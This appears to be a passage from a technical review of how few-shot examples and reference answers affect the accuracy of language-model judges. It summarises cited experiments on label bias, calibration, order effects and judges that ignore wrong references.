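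Few-shot examples lowered accuracy on MultiPref but raised it on Chat Hard, where Qwen 3 judges also chose between two responses. Each Chat Hard pair has a clear winner, but people agree only weakly about the pairs in MultiPref, so a few examples of other people's preferences may not help much with the next pair.

The 16 declines are also less independent than they look. The examples were chosen at random, and if every judge saw the same five for a given dataset, one unlucky set could have lowered most of the scores on it. The 22 results would then depend on only two random draws of examples.

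Few of these changes affected whether a judge passed. Across all the text, image, audio and video datasets, judges passed in 37.3% of cases without examples and 35.3% with them. The four smallest text judges passed equally often with and without examples.

Examples also mostly helped in a smaller experiment. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four judges with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters check whether responses met regulatory criteria, such as those of the EU's AI and data-protection laws. Five examples per criterion raised agreement with the reference labels by 11.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B. Agreement fell by 0.2 points for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest judge. There were only 49 annotated cases in total, so none of these changes is reliable on its own.

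### How many examples are enough?

The first few examples bring most of the benefit. Omar and colleagues tested zero to fifteen examples on five datasets, and in most cases the test statistic changed little after three to five. The irony dataset was more sensitive to the number of examples, and two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on a set of speech recordings. Going beyond five examples changed only four pass-or-fail outcomes.

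In the Qwen 3 experiment, going from three examples to seven raised the average by another 1.4 to 2.1 points but more than doubled the computation per verdict. *Noise-Response Calibration* tested OpenAI judges with up to twenty examples and still found a gain over using none.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tried as many as 128 examples, which made the average prompt about 50,000 characters long. The judge, GPT-4o, then a frontier model, rated another model's answers to 200 school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each example contained a problem, an answer, and the rating and reasons GPT-4o had given earlier without examples.

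Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed between two runs. Adding more examples made its ratings more consistent. Adding problems and answers without their ratings had almost no effect, so the benefit came from seeing how earlier cases were scored. To assess the quality of GPT-4o's evaluations, Song and colleagues had it compare those it wrote with and without many examples, and it preferred the ones written with many.

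Neither measure shows that the ratings became more accurate. A judge can give the same wrong rating every time, and examples taken from GPT-4o's own ratings are unlikely to correct its errors. The many-shot tests didn't include a small judge, so they don't show whether a small model can use a prompt that long.

### Two analogies from classification

Two studies from 2026 found much larger losses, but they tested models on sorting texts into fixed categories, not on judging. The results are useful as analogies because a judge's verdict is also a label. However, a news article's topic is usually obvious from its text, while a judge has to work out whether a response is good.

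Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives the models' F1 scores. For each topic, F1 combines the share of articles the model put there that belong there with the share of the topic's articles that it found. The maximum is 1.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
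| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The smallest model gained most from one example and lost nearly all of the gain at eight. Dwivedi and Soni attribute its low scores with no examples and with eight to badly formatted output. They think the model could recognise the topics but needed an example to format its answers correctly, and that a long prompt then disrupted the formatting again. The 70-billion-parameter model did best with no examples. The gains for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were too small to distinguish from chance with 200 articles.

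These scores are corrected. The first program used to extract answers failed on 19.5% of the 70B model's outputs without examples and on 76% with five, which gave the model an F1 of only 0.26 with five examples. A new program raised that to 0.79. Most of the apparent few-shot drop therefore came from failed answer extraction, but F1 was still 0.12 lower with five examples than without any.

The explanation for the fault isn't quite convincing. The old program, as printed, looks for a topic name anywhere in the output, so it would have accepted the long sentence that Dwivedi and Soni quote as a typical failure. The topic also appears more than 20 tokens into that sentence, past the limit on output length. The old program would have missed variant spellings such as "Science & Technology", but only about a quarter of the articles belong to that topic.

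The new program can also misread answers. Unless the output is exactly a topic name, the program picks the first topic name it finds, so it counts an answer that mentions "business" before settling on "World" as Business. Some of the remaining drop may therefore be measurement error too, and the same risk applies when measuring a judge's accuracy.

*LAMUS* (Wang, Pobbathi and Chen, 2026) had models label sentences from Texas criminal cases as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 65.4% to 50.5%. Always answering "fact" would have scored about 62%. Two legal models with 7 billion parameters scored below 62% without examples, and lost about 30 points each with them.

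The size of the loss depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. With another template, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 65.1% with five examples. The percentages fit a test set of 647 sentences, so the difference is 14 sentences, well within chance. With more examples, accuracy stayed between 64.9% and 66.2% up to 40, and clearly dropped only with 60 (60.4%) and 100 (53.9%). Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the generic examples and the language of Texas courts, but the examples also had a very different balance of labels from the test set.

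### The conditions for harm and benefit

Model size alone doesn't predict whether few-shot examples raise or lower a judge's accuracy. Judges of 3 to 14 billion parameters gained from examples more often than commercial judges did, and the same model could gain on one task and lose on another. The task, the starting accuracy and the number of examples explain more of the variation, though the evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

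| Condition | Observed effect of examples | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging safety | Gains for all three Qwen 3 judges and for nine of the eleven judges that Omar and colleagues tested on chatbot replies | Fairly strong, because two separate experiments agree, although many gains in the second were small |
| Labelling hate speech, abuse or loneliness | Gains in 17 of 18 cases for judges of 3 to 14 billion parameters | Fairly strong for these datasets, which cover labelling rather than the comparison of responses |
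| A model that can't yet produce the required format | A large gain from one example for Llama 3.1 8B | Clear, but from news classification and one fixed choice of example |
| Rating summaries, or choosing between responses on which people often disagree | Declines in 16 of 22 cases, for small and commercial judges alike | Moderate, because the declines come from only two datasets and possibly one draw of examples for each |
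| Pairs that the judge already gets right about 95% of the time | Declines of 0.8 to 3.1 points for the 4B Qwen 3 judge on Chat | Weak, since chance could explain the declines |
| Large numbers of examples | Declines for 8B models with eight examples on news and with 60 or more on legal text | Clear in classification, but not yet shown for small judges |
| Guidelines and illustrations added together | Declines for the weaker judges on TriviaQA | Weak as evidence about examples, because the guidelines and permitted answers changed too |

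## Why can examples mislead a small judge?

A judged example shows the judge a standard of quality, but the example's verdict, writing style and subject can also influence the next verdict. When there are several examples, their order and mix of verdicts can influence it too.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label balance | The judge leans towards the verdict that most of the examples have, mainly on borderline cases | Shown in a judge, but with one set of examples; shown repeatedly in classification |
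| Recency and order | Reordering the same examples changes the verdicts, and the last example counts most | Shown only in other tasks |
| Copying | The judge repeats a score from an example, or prefers responses that look like the examples' winners | Copying of answers shown only in other tasks; copying of surface features conjectured |
| Crowding out | Losses grow with the length of the prompt, and irrelevant text does similar harm | Irrelevant text changed one small judge's verdicts; a loss of accuracy is conjectured |
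| Mismatch | Examples from a different task help less or do harm | Shown only in other tasks |
| Broken format | More verdicts are unusable | Shown in a judge, but the effect is small and examples usually do the opposite |

### Early work on GPT-3

The idea that examples can bias a model comes from research on text classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled texts and had it label another. With four film reviews as examples, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of the reviews. With two examples, reversing the order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

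Much of this came from the model's bias toward the most common label in the examples and toward labels near the end of the prompt. The second bias could outweigh the first. With one prompt, which had three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the model's answers were negative.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that the order of the examples mattered for models of all sizes, including the largest at the time. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

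To test what models learn from examples, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance dropped by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, although one 6-billion-parameter model lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. Using random English words as labels lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The models seem to have learned from the examples mainly which answers were allowed and what kind of text to expect.

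If small judges use examples the same way, a few judged cases may teach them how to answer without teaching them what a good response is. But most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had not been trained to follow instructions, so current judges may learn more from the verdicts in the examples.

### Label bias as a shifted threshold

Suppose a judge answers Yes or No. The model gives each word a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between the two logits determines which word is more probable. Label bias adds a constant b to this difference, so the judge says Yes when

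logit(Yes) − logit(No) + b > 0.

The logits are those the judge would produce with neutral examples, and b, which is the same for every case, is the shift caused by the actual examples in the prompt.

Label bias changes borderline verdicts but not clear ones. If the difference for a poor response is −0.4, the probability of Yes without bias is 40% and the judge rejects it. If mostly-Yes examples add a bias b of 0.9, the total becomes 0.5 and the probability rises to 62%, so the judge accepts it. For a much worse response with a difference of −2, the same bias raises the total only to −1.1, and the judge still rejects it.

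A biased judge may still rank responses well. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one of their film-review prompts, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 68%, its accuracy was 94%.

Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the threshold without any labelled data. The user keeps the instruction and the examples but replaces the case with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give both labels the same probability. In one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty case removes the bias:

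calibrated score of a label = probability for the real case / probability for the empty case.

The verdict is the label with the higher score. For the judge above, a b of 0.9 gives the empty case a 71% probability of Yes. The poor response then scores 0.62 / 0.71 = 0.88 for Yes and 0.38 / 0.29 = 1.31 for No, so the judge rejects it again. This effectively raises the threshold for Yes from 50% to 71%.

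With eight examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the smallest GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 82%. The size of the gain depended on the empty text used for calibration. In a test with one example, accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 79.4% across different choices of that text, compared with 66.5% without calibration.

This method doesn't transfer directly to judging. "N/A" is neither a positive nor a negative film review, but it is a bad response to a request, so an unbiased judge should reject it. If the judge gives it a 5% probability of Yes, calibration treats that as a bias towards No, and the calibrated judge accepts any response above 5%. Pairwise judging avoids this problem because an unbiased judge should have no preference between two copies of "N/A".

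### Label balance in a video-answer judge

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested label balance directly in a small judge. Llama-3.1-8B accepted or rejected a model's answer to a question about a video by comparing it with the correct answer. The prompt contained four judged examples, and the verdict was Yes or No, whichever had the higher probability.

Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. In the resulting consensus, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted. The judge evaluated the same answers with different examples in its prompt. The kappas in the table measure its agreement with this consensus and can be calculated from the error counts.

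| Yes verdicts among the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects | Kappa | MSVD-QA: accepted | False accepts / false rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 0.36 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 | 0.34 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 0.17 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 | 0.21 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 0.30 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 | 0.35 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 0.19 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 | 0.21 |

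With three Yes examples in its prompt, the judge accepted far more answers than the humans did, but with three No examples its acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of theirs.

The total number of errors hardly shows the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with three Yes examples and 82 with the first balanced set. But with the balanced set, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancel out, so the acceptance rate is about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Reporting the acceptance rate as the video model's accuracy would give 86% with one set of examples and about 55% with another.

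Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting, so mostly-Yes examples would add to that lean, while mostly-No examples would first have to overcome it. The data support this only partly. With no examples, the judge accepted 77.7% of answers on the full MSVD-QA test set, well above the human rate on the sample. On NExT-QA it accepted 55.1%, close to the human rate, yet the jump there was larger. Another possible explanation, under the threshold model, is that many answers lie just below the threshold and few just above it, so a push towards Yes changes many verdicts and an equal push towards No changes few. The logits would show whether answers were distributed this way, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't save them.

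The larger weakness is that each skewed ratio had only one set of examples, used for both datasets, so the two jumps come from the same four examples. That set also had a different mix of question types, with more about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because accuracy differs by only about 9 points between question types. But that figure compares types of questions being judged, and doesn't measure the effect of changing the questions in the examples.

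In a further test with a single example, the judge's acceptance rate on NExT-QA ranged from 53.06% to 71.20% over five draws, and it was about 5 points higher on average with a Yes example than with a No example. The model that wrote the answers also received the examples in this test, so the range doesn't measure the judge alone. Ahmad and colleagues report that this model wrote identical answers on the 200-answer samples whatever the examples, but they don't explain why.

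Label balance mattered less in a much broader study of classification. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) gave models with 7 and 13 billion parameters eight examples for each of 197 two-label tasks. Bias barely grew until one label had only a single example or none. A three-to-one split is milder than seven-to-one, but it also leaves one label with a single example. Reif and Schwartz averaged over both directions of imbalance, so their results can't show whether the effect was one-sided.

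### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Some users save tokens by having a judge evaluate many cases in one conversation, where its earlier verdicts can act like examples. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had twelve models answer yes-or-no questions about program code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged a case both alone and after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% Yes, 90% No or evenly split.

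The history changed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. The standardised effect was about twice as large when the model had given mixed verdicts on a case judged alone as when it had always given the same verdict, which is consistent with the history shifting the model's threshold. The effect varied widely among small judges. Llama 3.2 3B was among the most affected, Qwen3.5 4B showed no clear effect, and Qwen3 4B's verdicts shifted in the opposite direction to those of most other models.

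Temkit concludes that earlier No verdicts have a stronger pull than earlier Yes verdicts, the reverse of the video result, but its numbers don't fit this conclusion. Temkit scores a mostly-No history by the change in the share of No verdicts, and the average score is −0.113, which means fewer No verdicts. The token probabilities for code review show the same shift. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B started with Yes probabilities of 0.13 and 0.14, which rose after both mostly-No and mostly-Yes histories. On code review, at least, any history of judging seems to have made these two models more lenient.

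### An odd number of examples in pairwise judging

A pairwise judge answers A or B, so mostly A verdicts in the examples could bias it towards the first response. An odd number of examples always leaves some imbalance. The most even split is two to one with three examples, three to two with five, and four to three with seven.

Judging every pair in both orders doesn't cancel a judge's lean towards position A. Let m be the margin by which an unbiased judge would favour the correct response (negative if it would favour the wrong one), and let b > 0 be the strength of the lean. The judge picks the correct response when it is in position A if m + b > 0, and when it is in position B if m − b > 0. If |m| > b, the lean doesn't change either verdict. If |m| < b, the judge picks A in both orders, and the pair counts as half right.

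Suppose that an unbiased judge gets 85 of 100 pairs right in both orders and 15 wrong in both. A lean then affects the 16 closest pairs, 12 that the judge had right and 4 that it had wrong. Position consistency falls to 0.84, accuracy on the consistent pairs is 73/84, or about 0.87, and

both-order accuracy = 0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 / 2 ≈ 0.81.

The judge's accuracy has fallen four points, towards 50%. A judge already near 50% would lose almost nothing, because the lean would affect about as many pairs it had judged wrongly as pairs it had judged correctly.

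Label imbalance among the examples might explain why the 4B Qwen 3 judge lost accuracy on Chat, where it started at 95%, and why the loss shrank as the number of examples rose from three to seven. This is a conjecture, because Jayarao and colleagues don't report how many of their example verdicts were A and how many were B. Their template shows only that a verdict follows each example. They also measured position consistency only for the baseline prompt and thinking mode, so we can't check whether the examples reduced it. On Safety, where the same judge also started well above 50%, examples raised accuracy, so any bias they introduced toward A or B must have lowered accuracy by less than their benefits raised it.

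### Order, copying and length

Newer models are less sensitive to the order of examples than GPT-3 was. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten different orders each, on classification and mathematics tasks. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the set changed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 1.3 and 1.7. If the 4B Qwen 3 judge varies about as much, a point or two of its 3.1-point decline on Chat could come from the choice and order of its examples.

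The last example seems to have extra influence on some newer models too. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, found this recency bias across nine open models.

Temkit's test can't show whether the position of skewed verdicts in a conversation affects a judge, because the skewed verdicts added no measurable shift. Temkit placed five verdicts, most of them No, at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or spread throughout, and the judges shifted by 0.36, 0.39 and 0.38. Fifty evenly split verdicts had already shifted the same two models by about 0.38 on average (0.30 and 0.45).

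Copying is easiest to see when a model has to supply facts. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, half of GPT-3's answers after four examples repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter should have. A pointwise judge might repeat a score in the same way. A repeated score isn't proof of copying, though, because models also choose some numbers more often than others. When Song and colleagues asked several models to pick a number from 1 to 10 at random, the most common picks differed between models.

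A judge might also rely on a surface feature of the examples. If the longer response wins in every example, the judge may learn to choose longer responses, and in the train case it would pick the friendly but wrong Response B. One could test this by lengthening the losing responses in the examples while keeping the verdicts the same.

Thakur and colleagues used crowding out to explain why weaker judges did worse with longer prompts. The Qwen 3 results only partly fit this explanation. With more examples, the 4B judge gained less on Reasoning, but it also lost less on Chat.

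Temkit's control tests the effect of irrelevant text more directly, by placing 50 trivial questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, in the conversation before each code review. This shifted the verdicts of Llama 3.2 3B by 0.18, compared with 0.45 for 50 evenly split earlier verdicts. For GPT-4.1 Nano, the shift was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Irrelevant text can therefore change a small judge's verdicts, but earlier judgments change them more. The control covered only 21 pieces of code and didn't measure accuracy.

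Large judges can apparently handle very long prompts. GPT-4o's ratings kept getting more consistent as the number of examples rose to 128, although Song and colleagues cite a test in which strong 2024 models began to miss pieces of information once a long text contained 32 of them.

### Mismatch and broken format

Min and colleagues tested mismatch by replacing the texts in the examples with random sentences from elsewhere. This lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. In one of them, a 6-billion-parameter model did worse on multiple-choice tasks than it did with no examples.

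The video experiment offers weak evidence against a similar effect in judges. All its examples came from NExT-QA, where correct answers are often phrases, while most answers in MSVD-QA are single words. Apart from the mostly-Yes set, agreement with the human consensus was about as good on MSVD-QA as on NExT-QA. Examples from MSVD-QA might have worked better, but Ahmad and colleagues didn't try any.

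Examples usually improve the output format, as they did for the 0.6B Qwen 3 judge. But on Reasoning, the 1.7B judge's format errors rose from 0.57% to 1.64% with three examples, and its accuracy fell by 0.7 points. If badly formatted verdicts were marked wrong, its accuracy on valid verdicts was 66.2% in both cases, so the format errors alone could explain the drop.

Formatting errors can't explain why the 4B judge got worse on Chat, because three examples removed the few it had made. For the 0.6B judge on Reasoning, better formatting even hid part of the drop in accuracy. With five examples, its accuracy on valid verdicts fell from about 55.7% to 49.5%, while its published score fell by only two points. Faulty answer extraction can instead exaggerate the harm, as it did in the news-classification study.

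### Remedies for each mechanism

The simplest remedy for label bias is to use equal numbers of examples with each verdict. In the video experiment, both balanced sets kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human consensus, but so did the mostly-No set. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against mostly-Yes examples than for exact balance. Ahmad and colleagues point out that people often choose good responses as illustrations, which makes mostly-Yes sets likely. Balance alone doesn't make a judge reliable, since kappa with the balanced sets was at most 0.35.

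In pairwise judging, the examples should stay the same when the judged responses swap places. If the responses in the examples swap too, the examples' verdicts also switch between A and B. A judge that leans toward the letter the examples favour then favours the same response in both orders, so it looks consistent even though it has no good reason for the preference.

Calibration can correct a bias that remains, but contextual calibration is a poor choice for current judges. Reif and Schwartz found that it brought little or no gain and often made instruction-tuned models more biased. They suspect that the inputs it uses to estimate bias, such as "N/A", differ too much from what these models saw in training. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, adds that the method can fail when inputs contain several sentences, as most judged responses do. A later method, batch calibration, estimates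 the bias from the model's outputs on the test cases, but a judge's high average probability of Yes could mean that most of the responses are good, not that the judge is biased.

Reif and Schwartz's leave-one-out calibration suits judges better because it uses real cases with known verdicts. The user removes one example from the prompt, has the model judge it using the remaining examples, and repeats this for every example. If the average probability of Yes is 0.9 for the examples that deserve a Yes and 0.5 for those that deserve a No, the new threshold is the midpoint, 0.7. This takes one extra call per example, made once per prompt rather than once per case. With 8 or 16 examples, the method clearly beat contextual calibration and a variant that uses random words from the task. Those tests covered classification. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration for judges but did not try it.

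To deal with order effects, Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders of the examples and kept the one that scored best on separate labelled data. In classification, the chosen order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test set, and about 250 labelled cases were enough to choose it. The best order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another, so a user would have to repeat the search for each task. It takes less work to draw new examples for every case, as Song and colleagues did. This keeps the examples from biasing the judge in the same direction on every case, but a server can no longer reuse its computation for a fixed set of examples.

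Drawing examples several times also guards against a lucky result. Ahmad and colleagues tested a prompt with one example on NExT-QA. With the first example they drew, the score was 16.1 points higher than with none, but the average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance. They recommend reporting the mean and spread of at least four draws.

The remedies for the other mechanisms have less support. The mismatch results in classification suggest drawing examples from the task at hand. Varying the length and style of the winning responses should make surface features less useful to copy, and repeating the instruction after the examples might keep them from crowding it out. Neither of these last two remedies has been tested.

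Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each case, so that earlier verdicts can't influence later ones. Where that costs too much, it suggests mixing cases likely to pass with cases likely to fail. The evidence for mixing is weak. In the unmixed batch, the share of No verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, but the good cases came first and the bad ones last, so the share would have risen even if earlier verdicts had no influence.

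## When does a reference answer help a judge, and when does it mislead?

A reference answer lets a judge simply compare texts, as in the train case, instead of having to recall or work out a correct response itself.

A simple model shows which judges should gain. Suppose a pairwise judge knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, so it gets (1 + k) / 2 of the pairs right. With a reference, it compares the texts correctly in a share c of cases, guesses in the rest, and gets (1 + c) / 2 right. The gain is

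(c − k) / 2.

A reference answer raises the accuracy of a judge with k = 0.4 and c = 0.8 from 70% to 90%, while a stronger judge with k = 0.8 and c = 0.9 gains only 5 points. A judge too weak to compare two texts gains nothing, which may be why references helped the 1.7B and 4B Qwen 3 judges on average but not the 0.6B one.

The model treats a response that differs from the reference as wrong. This works when there is only one right answer, such as the length of a train journey, but not for most writing. Suppose an article reports that a council voted 7 to 2 to close a bridge in March for repairs, and that buses will take another route. The reference summary is "The council will close the bridge in March for repairs." The first response is "Two councillors opposed the March closure of the bridge, which will divert buses." The second is "The council will close the bridge in May for repairs."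 Only the first is faithful to the article, but it mentions opponents and buses that the reference leaves out. The second gets the month wrong but otherwise matches the reference word for word, so a judge that looks for similarity may well prefer it.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Pasting a reference into the prompt isn't enough. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judge 1,385 pairs of responses in both orders. The pairs came from five datasets with human verdicts, and GPT-4o wrote the references.

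The reference improved accuracy more when the prompt explained how to use it. Adding it under a heading in one older prompt, without mentioning it in the judging rules, raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, from 72.3% to 74.0%. Shi and colleagues designed RefEval, a prompt that describes the reference as correct and tells the judge to check facts against it, compare how closely each response matches it, and mark down anything that goes beyond it. RefEval reached 79.1%, 5.4 points above the 73.7% for a similar prompt without the reference. A third prompt, which simply has the judge pick the response more similar to the reference, scored 77.7%.

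The instructions mattered most for small judges. Among the six judges with 9 billion parameters or fewer, pasting in the reference raised average accuracy by 1.5 points and RefEval raised it by 6.6. For the two largest judges, the gains were 1.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
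| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |

Starting accuracy seems to predict the gain better than model size does. The 12B Mistral Nemo started almost as low as Mistral 7B and gained the most, while Qwen2.5-14B started high and lost a little. The changes for individual judges in this table average 4.2 points, not the 5.4 given in the paper's summary.

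The test data probably favours judges that use reference answers. Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of one dataset, partly because they are more subjective. Good responses differ most on these tasks. Another dataset contains rejected responses designed to look attractive while departing from the request, so a rule against extra content should work well there. On MT-Bench, which includes writing and role-play conversations, RefEval scored 76.7%, compared with 76.5% for an older prompt without a reference.

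References also helped when the judge served as a reward model. Shi and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on their own judgments of their responses. The models scored about 5 points higher on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with GPT-4's, when they judged with references than when they judged without them. Both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics, but the 7B model gained less on creative tasks.

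### When more than one response is acceptable

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares how well a judge finds errors in news summaries and in short answers to factual questions, with or without a reference and with or without the source material. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not published, so the results may not carry over to small judges.

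The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Evidence shown to the judge | News summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For short answers, the reference worked better than the source. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct short answer usually repeats the reference, so the judge can easily accept it. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it was only slightly higher with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

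For summaries, the reference alone was no better than no evidence, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both the article and the reference. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to what the reference leaves out. If a faithful sentence mentions something the reference omits, like the buses in the bridge example, the judge finds no support for it in the reference and reports an error. They also suggest that the judge favours the reference because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a long article, but they didn't test this.

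Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the harm. First, the judge read each summary three times and an error reported in any reading counted, which raises the number of false accusations in every condition. Second, the prompts differed only in the evidence. Since RefEval's instructions made such a difference, a prompt explaining that good summaries can cover different points might prevent some false accusations.

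References can also help judges compare summaries. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, they raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5% on pairs of summaries written to detailed instructions. Such instructions narrow what a good summary can contain. A pairwise judge also only has to choose the better response, so if both contain material missing from the reference, the penalties for that material may partly cancel. The closest evidence that references harm small judges on open-ended writing is Qwen3-8B's 1.6-point drop on legal writing, a small effect in a single category.

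### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

A judge can also fail by ignoring the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to mark sentence-long answers as correct or incorrect according to the reference. For example, they changed the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A judge that follows the reference should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan".

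Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows how many points of accuracy each judge lost compared with the original references, on general questions from NQ-Open and science questions from SciQ. Half of the answers matched the reference, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

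| Judge | General, random | General, plausible | Science, random | Science, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 4.1 | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 3.5 | 41.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
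| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Larger open judges were no better than smaller ones at following the reference. GPT-5 almost always followed it, so not all judges fail to follow the reference, although Lee and colleagues describe the failure as common to all of them.

The small judges failed in different ways. When random answers replaced the references for the science questions, Qwen3-4B correctly rejected 91% of the answers that contradicted the new reference but accepted only 18% of those that matched it. It seems to have accepted answers only when they agreed with both the reference and its own knowledge. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering accepted 93% of the matching answers, but also 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

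Random replacements are an extreme test. A judge that rejects Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy breaks its instructions but is right about the book. Plausible replacements are closer to the errors found in real answer keys, and on general questions they lowered the small judges' scores by only 1 to 4 points.

The evidence is more encouraging for cases where the reference is right and the judge is wrong. Judges most need a reference in these cases, but it wouldn't help them if they always relied on their own knowledge instead. For questions that a judge had answered wrongly, Lee and colleagues replaced the correct reference with the judge's own answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, which suggests that judges follow a correct reference even when they would have answered differently. They may be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Judges also followed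 replaced references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where their knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

Prompt changes only partly reduced the problem, and Lee and colleagues tested them only on GPT-4o. On general questions with randomly replaced references, telling the model to rely solely on the reference cut the loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Few-shot examples with replaced references cut it only to 33.3 and didn't help on the science questions.

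### References written by the judge itself

If no stronger model is available, the judge can answer the request first and use its own answer as the reference, but this adds no outside knowledge. In the train case, a judge that miscalculates the trip as 1 hour 45 minutes would have a reference that supports the wrong response.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Do Before You Judge* with eleven judges, including Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Each judge marked other models' answers to MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, as correct or incorrect. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the question before giving a verdict. The new prompt added the judge's own earlier answer, labelled simply as the reference answer.

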